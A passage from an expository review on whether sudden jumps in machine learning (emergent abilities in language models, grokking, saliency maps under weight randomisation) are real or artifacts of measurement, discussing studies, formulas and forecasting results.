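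His other example is U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. He doubted that any change of metric would make such a curve look smooth or predictable. In the simple model behind the scoring explanation, exact match is the per-token probability raised to a power, so it rises whenever that probability does and can't produce the fall.

Multiple-choice tests can produce one, however, because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 0.02 to the correct option, 0.01 to each of three wrong ones, and the rest to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives 0.10 to the correct option, 0.15 to a tempting wrong one and 0.05 to each of the other two. The answer has gone from right to wrong even though the probability of the correct option has risen fivefold.

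Pooling easy and hard questions can also create a flat stretch in the overall score. In a 2024 study that Berti and colleagues describe, Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions by difficulty. As models got larger, scores on the hard questions fell before they rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled, so the overall score hardly moved until both were rising. Wu and Lo then fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions and forecast the overall score better than the usual S-shaped curve. Berti and colleagues warn that the method uses retrospective data to sort the questions and locate the threshold.

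*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, provides the most extensive evidence that some jumps are real. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text, instead of against model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models used the same design, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese text.

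Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores on all 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation. If performance is rescaled so that guessing scores zero, the pattern is

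performance = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η,

where L is the loss, η the threshold, and f a function that increases as the loss falls.

A comparison among the 12 tests suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. RACE, a reading comprehension test, is multiple-choice like MMLU, and TriviaQA uses exact match like GSM8K, yet scores on RACE and TriviaQA improved from the beginning. A harsh metric was therefore not enough to produce a flat stretch in these models. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty. The scoring explanation can accommodate this, since scores on easier questions start to rise visibly sooner, but it then needs both difficulty and the metric to explain which tests look emergent.

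They also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the model gave to the correct option rose only once the loss had fallen below the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was unrelated to answering questions.

With several options, the Brier score is the sum over the options of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose there are four options and the correct answers are spread evenly over them. A model that always puts its whole probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Since guessing evenly scores 0.75, a score that improves but stays above 0.75 may only mean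 that the model has learned to spread its guesses. The early improvement on MMLU and C-Eval was of this kind.

This bears on the LaMDA rescoring, in which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues infer from the size of the plotted values that the score had been divided by the number of options. On that assumption, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks they count, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth decline would then mostly show smaller models becoming less badly calibrated, and the jump would still be visible once the level of guessing was marked on the plot. The original data could settle whether the score was divided this way. If it was, the best evidence that rescoring removes jumps from multiple-choice tests is largely undermined, and the case for elimination rests almost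 entirely on the GPT-3 arithmetic.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also scored MMLU and the CommonsenseQA test with a continuous measure based on probabilities, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. But the scores in Du and colleagues' plots climb gradually past the threshold, so these results are better evidence that improvement starts at a definite point than that performance leaps. Du and colleagues also did not apply a continuous measure to GSM8K, where exact match on worked solutions might flatten the early part of the curve in the way Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

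The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their set-up, since a different tokenizer or training text would change the loss. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which loss poorly predicted performance even among models with the same starting point. Elhady and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to adapt it to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other on a mixture with 20% English. The two predicted text in the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Berti and colleagues consider this a direct contradiction of Du and colleagues. That seems too strong, because Du and colleagues claimed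 only that loss predicts performance for a fixed body of training text, and Elhady and colleagues varied the text. The experiment does show that a low loss is not sufficient for the ability.

A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, again as Berti and colleagues report it, suggests why a real threshold might exist. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, models learned them. A similar transition occurred with model size, and both transitions were visible in the loss on held-out text. The proposed explanation, which does not depend on how answers are scored, is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it for whatever reduces the loss most. Once the model is large enough, storing the biographies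 reduces the loss more than using the same capacity for something else.

### Redrawing the axes

A more general objection to both sides is that stretching an axis can make almost any curve look smooth or sharp, so there may be no fact about which jumps are real. Some of Wei's critics said that his plots looked abrupt only because model size was on a logarithmic scale. He redrew one with a linear scale, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He also defended the logarithmic scale on the grounds that developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

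The objection is correct about steepness. Rescaling the vertical axis can put any list of scores that rise with model size on a straight line. So the mere existence of a metric that makes a curve smooth, or of one that makes it jump, is not evidence of anything.

Some features of a curve survive any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. A score that is the same for five model sizes in a row stays the same, and a fall followed by a rise remains one. Flat stretches and U-shapes are in this respect better evidence than steep slopes, provided that the flat stretch is not just an effect of a small test set. Rescoring the original outputs with edit distance can still reveal progress along a flat stretch, which rescaling cannot do, because edit distance distinguishes among wrong answers that exact match scores the same.

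A metric is less arbitrary if its cutoff comes from the task rather than from the researcher. In the autoencoder experiment of the previous section, Schaeffer and colleagues picked the cutoff that turned smooth errors into a jump, whereas the rule that 37 is a wrong answer to 15 + 23 comes from arithmetic. A metric should also have a known value for a model with no ability at the task, and it should not improve while the model still has none, as the raw Brier score can. It helps if researchers choose the metric before they see the curve and use it on many tasks. If the same metric rises steadily on some tests and has a flat stretch on others, the difference reflects the tests.

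The most useful criterion for choosing a score is prediction. If a smooth score measured on small models forecasts what large models can do, choosing that score is not arbitrary, even if nobody cares about the score for its own sake.

### A sudden ability on a smooth base

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for accepting both the smooth curve and the jump. He compares the model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Her new ability is real even though the height she can jump rose steadily, and a coach who tracks that height can predict roughly when she will clear the hurdle.

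Barak is less hopeful about predicting the abilities of language models. In the hurdle example, everyone knows which smooth quantity matters and how high the bar is. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of correct steps, and people may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it. A developer might therefore predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. So one can accept that a smooth quantity underlies the jump and still deny that the jump is predictable. A forecast requires a quantity to follow, a trend in it, and a rule for getting from that quantity to the ability. The GPT-3 rescoring supplied the first two for arithmetic, in hindsight.

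The two sides partly disagree about what needs explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the shape of a curve, which depends on the scoring method. Wei and Barak are talking about a change in what a model can do, and rescoring a small model's wrong sums doesn't make them right. An artifact explanation can therefore be entirely correct about the curve without casting doubt on the change in ability. But if it is correct, we can no longer infer a sudden reorganisation inside the network from the sharp curve.

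Some writers would call only the reorganisation emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, hold that no accuracy curve can settle whether an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. That requires finding a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without describing individual weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise complains that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, which he locates in capabilities of the whole system that can't be reduced to the behaviour of its parts. By these standards an ability could emerge gradually, and neither Wei's jumps nor their removal would be strong evidence either way. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's list haven't been tested in this way. For someone worried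 about a dangerous ability arriving without warning, though, the first question is whether it can be forecast.

### How good the forecasts are

Small models often score zero, which is one obstacle to a forecast. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by letting a model retry each question until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. Their method, PassUntil, estimates the chance of success as r/K, where r is the required number of successes (1 or 2 in practice) and K is the number of tries. It can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, and it keeps the strict standard for a right answer, so it doesn't need a surrogate of the kind Wei doubted.

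If the loss on each token of the answer follows the same power law, the success rate PU of a model with N parameters obeys the accuracy formula of the previous section. A plot of log(−log PU) against log N should then be a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the line to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the score of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this both for each test as a whole and for each question separately, adding up the forecasts for the questions. The percentages in brackets are errors relative to the actual score.

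| Test | Actual score | Forecast for the test as a whole | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming (code series) | 5.99% | 6.55% (9.3% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval (mixed series) | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (2.9% too high) |
| Date Understanding (mixed series) | 0.346% | 0.377% (9.0% too high) | 0.352% (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie (mixed series) | 0.261% | 0.238% (8.7% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

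The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the smallest of the eight. Of these tests, Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji, is the one researchers usually cite as emergent, and the more elaborate method did worse on it than the simple one. The forecasts also extend only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one used to make them, and that model still fails at least 94% of the time on every test. The forecasts show a regular trend at the low end of the curve. Wei wanted to know whether that trend continues through the steep part, which can't be determined from models this small.

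There is reason to doubt that it always does. Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate grew faster and faster compared with the straight line. They call this accelerated emergence, and prove that a chain of independent steps can't cause it if each step follows the power law. Easy steps improve quickly at first, then the hardest step limits the total, so the combined success rate can only keep to the line or fall behind it. If that result applies to these tasks, all-or-nothing scoring of several steps doesn't explain their accelerated emergence.

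Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain more than one mechanism for the task, and that the better one takes over as models grow. A formula with two mechanisms fits the curves more closely, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial. Differences in difficulty among the questions could have a similar effect, because a very low average success rate mostly reflects the few questions a model can already do, and these may change with size. They used only 20 questions per task and assumed these were about equally hard. They also say that they only fitted curves to the tasks that showed emergence and did not predict them.

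Snell and colleagues attempted the harder problem, starting from models whose scores are no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, moves the point at which scores leave the floor towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, located the bend in each case, and extrapolated back to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. They model performance as

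performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pre-training loss, B the floor, A the slope and E the loss at which improvement begins. For D fine-tuning examples they set E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, fit all the constants together, and read off E at the number of examples in the prompt.

They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical), using partly trained versions of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true bend on all four tests. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In some cases the forecast worked using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the bend.

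An error of 0.1 nats in the forecast threshold may correspond to a large difference in model size. Suppose that the loss is a fixed minimum plus a power of model size, and that the forecast threshold is 0.5 nats above the minimum. If the true threshold is 0.1 nats lower, the model has to get within 0.4 nats of the minimum. That takes a model about twice as large as forecast if the exponent is −0.3, and about nine times as large if it is −0.1. These figures are illustrative, and Snell and colleagues' error was often well below 0.1 nats.

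A fourfold lead in compute is also short. Each PaLM model had roughly eight times as many parameters as the one before it, so Google might not have been able to use the method to forecast an ability emerging in the next model. The method predicts where improvement begins, but not how fast it will go. Larger open models had also already shown the rise on all four benchmarks. Using such benchmarks is a sensible way to validate a method, but it is easier than forecasting an ability that no model yet has. Berti and colleagues add that nobody knows whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up its arrival.

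Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in 2023 that we should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming, then addressed the difficulty of prediction with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). According to Berti and colleagues' summary, they studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how the log-probability of the correct answer is converted into a score. Each step of the conversion weakens the relationship with scale. In the invented example of the tempting wrong option, the probability of the correct answer can improve smoothly, but the score also depends on what happens to the wrong options, so a forecaster has to predict those too. The study diagnoses the problem but offers no forecast whose error could be compared with the others. It also qualifies the earlier argument by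 showing that a smooth quantity underlying the score is not enough to predict the score.

Other methods have predicted performance reasonably well, within limits. Berti and colleagues also report that Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted loss from compute and then performance from loss, with relative errors of 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on past BIG-Bench results, and it accounted for more than 95% of the variation when results were held out at random. It did worse on emergent tasks than on others, and it also did worse on unseen combinations of models and tasks, which are what a frontier developer would need to predict.

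### One training run per size

All of this treats a model's score as a function of its size or loss. But a developer usually trains each size from only one random starting point (a "seed"), and another seed might have given a different result. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on counting and on addition. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose smoothly with size.

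A made-up example shows how this affects an ordinary scaling curve. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average over many runs rises fairly evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. Someone who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%, and about 71% of the time those scores jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there.

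The two groups stayed separate under a smooth measure. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values, and continued training with 80 seeds on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the distribution of loss per token across seeds still had more than one peak (p < 0.001). So a particular network either acquires the ability or doesn't, much as Wei supposed, but the probability of acquiring it changes gradually, which is perhaps closer to the view of Schaeffer and colleagues. The change from one group to two was abrupt, and it did not always happen at the model size where a single-seed curve starts to rise sharply.

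As an explanation of the original jumps, this experiment has the same weakness as all creation experiments. It shows that luck with seeds can produce a sharp curve in small transformers and in partly reset ones, but not that luck produced the curves for GPT-3 or PaLM. Testing that would take hundreds of full training runs, which hardly anyone could afford.

Sun and Wang (2025), another study in Berti and colleagues' survey, examined two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems from the number of models. The models came from many developers and had different training data, and if each family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve will still be smooth.

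If Zhao and colleagues' result holds for large models, a developer could at best forecast the odds that the next training run will produce the ability. So far nobody has published such odds for a frontier model in advance and then checked them. Existing forecasts are accurate over short extrapolations, mostly for abilities that somebody had already seen. They refute the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, but they give much less support to the hope that we will have warning of a particular one.

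## Grokking: delayed learning reproduced in linear models

Grokking is a jump that happens in a single network during training, whereas the jumps in language models appear when researchers compare networks of different sizes. The network fits its training data early but gets unseen examples right only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly rose above chance before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

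The suspected artifact is again the scoring. If accuracy does not reflect steady improvement until some threshold, a network could seem to learn late without any change in how it works. The delay alone would then not show that the network first memorises its examples and later learns the rule, though that is a natural conclusion to draw.

### A linear model with a late jump

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced a late jump in one of the simplest models that can learn. A "teacher" is a fixed list of d random numbers. It labels an input, also a list of d random numbers, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A "student" starts with its own random list, and gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce the error, moves that list towards the teacher's. The training loss is the student's average squared error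 on N training inputs, and the test loss is its average squared error on new ones. The student computes a weighted sum throughout training, so it can't switch to a second method.

Its answers are numbers that can be more or less wrong, so accuracy needs a definition. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε, a construction they took from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. The errors follow a bell curve, so accuracy depends only on the loss L:

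accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. A loss equal to ε gives an accuracy of 68%, and a loss of ε/4 gives 95%.

Test accuracy rises later because the training inputs are a limited sample and vary very little in some directions. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they count in full on new inputs. How much this matters depends on λ = d/N, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1, both losses eventually shrink at the rate 4η(1 − √λ)² per step, where η is the learning rate, and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². The delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is the time the test loss takes to fall by that factor:

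delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

With η = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 41 steps for λ = 0.1, 720 for λ = 0.5 and 56,000 for λ = 0.9. It applies in the limit of very small thresholds. For ε = 0.001, which Levi and colleagues used in many of their experiments, their loss equations give a delay closer to 20,000 steps at λ = 0.9.

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
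|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,500 | 0.00023 | 0.021 | 96% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0086 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 20,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 100% | 89% |
| 40,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 100% | 100% |

The test loss falls about sixfold between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and about sixfold again between steps 10,000 and 20,000. The first fall adds 16 points to test accuracy and the second adds 42, because the second brings the typical error below the threshold ε. The student doesn't change suddenly at that point, and a different ε would have put the jump at a different step. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking "in this setting" is an artifact of how accuracy is defined. They don't claim to explain Power and colleagues' result, and write in their abstract only that a sharp rise in accuracy "may not imply"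 a change from memorising to understanding.

The linear student is a better control than the vision networks in the dispute over emergent abilities, because a weighted sum clearly lacks the disputed property. But it resembles the original less closely. Its test accuracy is already climbing at step 1,000, whereas Power and colleagues' network stayed near chance for a hundred times as long as it took to fit the training data. The student's lag is also real, and the threshold only makes its slow, steady improvement appear to come late. At step 5,000 its test loss is more than 100 times its training loss, and changing the score would not make it good at new inputs.

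### Replacing accuracy with loss

A network that does modular arithmetic scores every possible answer and picks the highest. So it too has a threshold, where the right answer's score overtakes the others, and it might have been approaching that threshold smoothly all along. If so, the ordinary test loss, which depends on the probability given to the right answer, should improve steadily during the delay.

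In Power and colleagues' division example, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall. The linear student in Levi and colleagues' basic model can't reproduce this rise, because its test loss changes at a rate that is never positive (−4η times the training loss).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found much the same on modular addition. Their test loss stayed high long after the training loss had fallen, then dropped suddenly. They describe grokking itself in terms of loss, with the two losses first moving apart and later coming together. Changing the measure removed the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance, but the delay in grokking remains when measured by loss, so the accuracy threshold cannot have produced it.

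That still doesn't establish that these networks went from memorising to a general rule. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinay, who had earlier studied the linear student, found the same odd loss behaviour in logistic regression, a linear model that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. When the data are almost, but not quite, separable by such a boundary, the model can overfit for an arbitrarily long time before it reaches the correct solution, and its test loss does not fall steadily. The effect seems to need special data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes another recent study in which a linear classifier trained on separable data usually did not grok on standard test data. Still, because a linear model can produce the effect, neither the accuracy curve nor the loss curve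 can show what kind of change took place inside a network.

### What the networks learned

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out from its weights how it computes the answer.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The first layer of weights converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network combines these, using the identities of school trigonometry, into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score proportional to

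cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. One frequency isn't enough, because other answers come too close. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 where the correct one gets 1. With k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account comes partly from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five lowered the test loss by 70%, from an already tiny 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions of internal activity that carry these waves to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

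Because they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies. It is low if the general algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those waves are removed from the output. It is low if the network can still answer from memory. Training divides into three phases.

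| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data) of circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes, but the network relies less and less on memorisation to keep it low. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, because the general algorithm can reach the same loss with smaller weights than memorising can. Meanwhile, the memorised part interferes with the answers to unseen pairs, and test performance recovers once that part is gone.

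The restricted measure is close to an elimination experiment on the delay. If the remnants of memorisation hold test accuracy down, then deleting them by hand should raise it earlier. Restricting a partly trained network to the key frequencies did improve its accuracy before training had removed those remnants. The linear student could not have provided this kind of evidence about a transformer, however closely their curves matched.

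So these networks really did change from memorising to using a general method, and the artifact explanation fails for them. The sudden-insight explanation also fails, because the general method developed gradually, well before test scores improved. Windows on Theory makes a similar point about networks that learn parities, where the error and loss drop abruptly while the relevant weights change gradually.

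### From one network to another

Nanda and colleagues' networks are also stand-ins, though much closer to the original. Power and colleagues' best-known example has two layers rather than one, does division rather than addition, and was trained without weight decay. The change of task probably matters least. Power and colleagues point out that, leaving zero aside, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers renamed, and angles can be subtracted as easily as added. They also found a circular arrangement of the numbers in the output weights of a network trained on modular addition.

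Weight decay is harder to dismiss. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that favours simpler solutions), and excluded loss did not rise in the run they show, which suggests that the general algorithm never formed. Yet the division network did grok without weight decay, given a million steps instead of 40,000 epochs. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) also cites work by Gromov in which two-layer networks grokked on modular arithmetic with no regularisation at all. Nanda and colleagues suspect that optimiser instabilities can act as hidden regularisation in such cases. Unless that or something similar happened in the original network, their explanation of why the memorised part disappears doesn't apply to it, even if their explanation of the algorithm does.

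The algorithm varies somewhat. According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that some trained networks use the circular method, which they call the "clock", while others use a qualitatively different one they call the "pizza". *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports a recent claim by McCracken and colleagues that transformers and simpler networks all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. Who is right makes little difference to the dispute about artifacts, since every candidate is a general method for adding numbers.

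### Whether the two kinds of grokking share a cause

Even if the threshold does not explain the original delay, the linear student and the transformer might still generalise late for the same reason. Their similar response to data is only weak evidence of this, because almost any account of overfitting predicts that more training data will shorten the delay. The student's delay shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows, and Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs.

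*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) argues for a shared mechanism. It reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and finds that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs lengthens the delay. The proposed explanation covers any search guided by both error and complexity. That describes a transformer trained with weight decay fairly well, but it does not obviously describe the basic linear student, which has a delay even though nothing in its training penalises complexity.

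A more direct comparison is to ask whether the delay comes from the features a network computes or from how its last layer uses them. The linear student's features are its inputs, which never change. With more training examples than dimensions and no noise in the labels, fitting new weights to the training data by ordinary least squares would recover the teacher exactly, even before the first step of training. The entire delay therefore comes from the slowness of gradient descent.

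Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ran a test of this sort on addition modulo 31. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. Throughout this window, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The features changed over the same period, with the share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b rising from about 0.02 to 0.12. At each point, they fitted a new output layer to the current features using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did.

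These networks seem to have had both kinds of delay. First the features had to develop, which has no counterpart in the linear student. Then the output layer took thousands of updates to use them, which looks much like the student's lag. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual update rule that moves the weights a fixed distance however small the gradient is, so the relative lengths of the two delays may be different in ordinary training.

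*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) places the useful structure even earlier. It extracts the phases of the waves from the input weights of networks trained on modular addition and uses them to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks, and also did well when built from networks that had fitted their training data but not yet generalised. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, some of the 95.8% may be due to the construction, because whoever builds the idealised network already knows the form of the solution. A comparison with idealised networks built from random phases would show how much the construction contributes.

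*To Grok Grokking* cites a 2025 result that recursive feature machines, which learn features but are neither neural networks nor trained by gradient descent, also grok modular arithmetic. This suggests that the delay in modular arithmetic has more to do with finding the right features than with anything peculiar to transformers, and it further distinguishes these cases from the linear student. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), which found that the existing explanations of grokking have uneven support across tasks, architectures and training settings. One would expect this if "grokking" names a curve shape that several different causes can produce.

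## Saliency maps that look the same when the network is random

With saliency maps, the appearance is a picture, whereas in the disputes over emergent abilities and grokking it was the shape of a curve. A saliency map is a heat map of an image in which the brightest pixels are supposed to be those that mattered most to a network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "junco" (a small bird) and the map highlights the bird, people tend to conclude that the network recognised the bird and not the branch it was sitting on. Developers use these maps to look for faults, such as an X-ray network that relies on a label in the corner instead of the bone.

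The simplest method takes the gradient of the score S that the network gives to a class, with respect to the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

In a gradient map, the value at each pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, and some later methods produce much cleaner maps. One of these, Guided Backprop, calculates the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so people may be inclined to judge a method by how convincing its maps look.

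### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed comparing the map a method produces for a trained network with the map it produces for the same image when the network's weights are random. Their main example was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and produced a new map after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

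| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class score | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Object still visible, signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Object still visible, signs scrambled |
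| Guided Backprop | Gradient with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Almost none |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels, either with the signs or by absolute value. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) compares the directions of their local gradients. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the other measures stayed high. Much of this is because both methods multiply by the input image. A handwritten digit on a black background remains recognisable when its pixels are multiplied by random numbers, because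 the background pixels are zero and stay zero.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

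Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training, yet its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop.

### What an unchanged map proves

One conclusion from these results is that a map which stays the same when the weights are random can't be evidence about what the network learned. Another, which needs different evidence, is that edge detection produced the trained network's map.

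The experiment supports the claim about evidence fairly directly. If the map would have highlighted the bird's outline whether or not the network had learned anything, seeing the outline is no reason to think the network had learned something. The test also starts from the original case, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used vision networks as stand-ins for language models. Adebayo and colleagues kept the image, the network's design and the map-making method, removed the learned weights, and got the same picture, so the learned weights were not necessary for it.

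The map may still be correct, because the trained network may really rely on the bird even though a random network would produce the same picture. Similarly, either the heater or the sun could have pushed the thermometer to its limit.

The claim about edge detection concerns what actually produced the map, but the edge detector is only a creation experiment. Nobody used an edge detector to make the saliency maps, so the claim must mean that the saliency method does something equivalent inside the network. To support it, researchers would need to find a mechanism that operates in the trained network, as well as images for which edge detection and reliance on learned features would produce different maps.

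Adebayo and colleagues offer a mechanism for a very small network, in which a filter of 3 × 3 weights slides over the image and the network adds up the ReLU outputs. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

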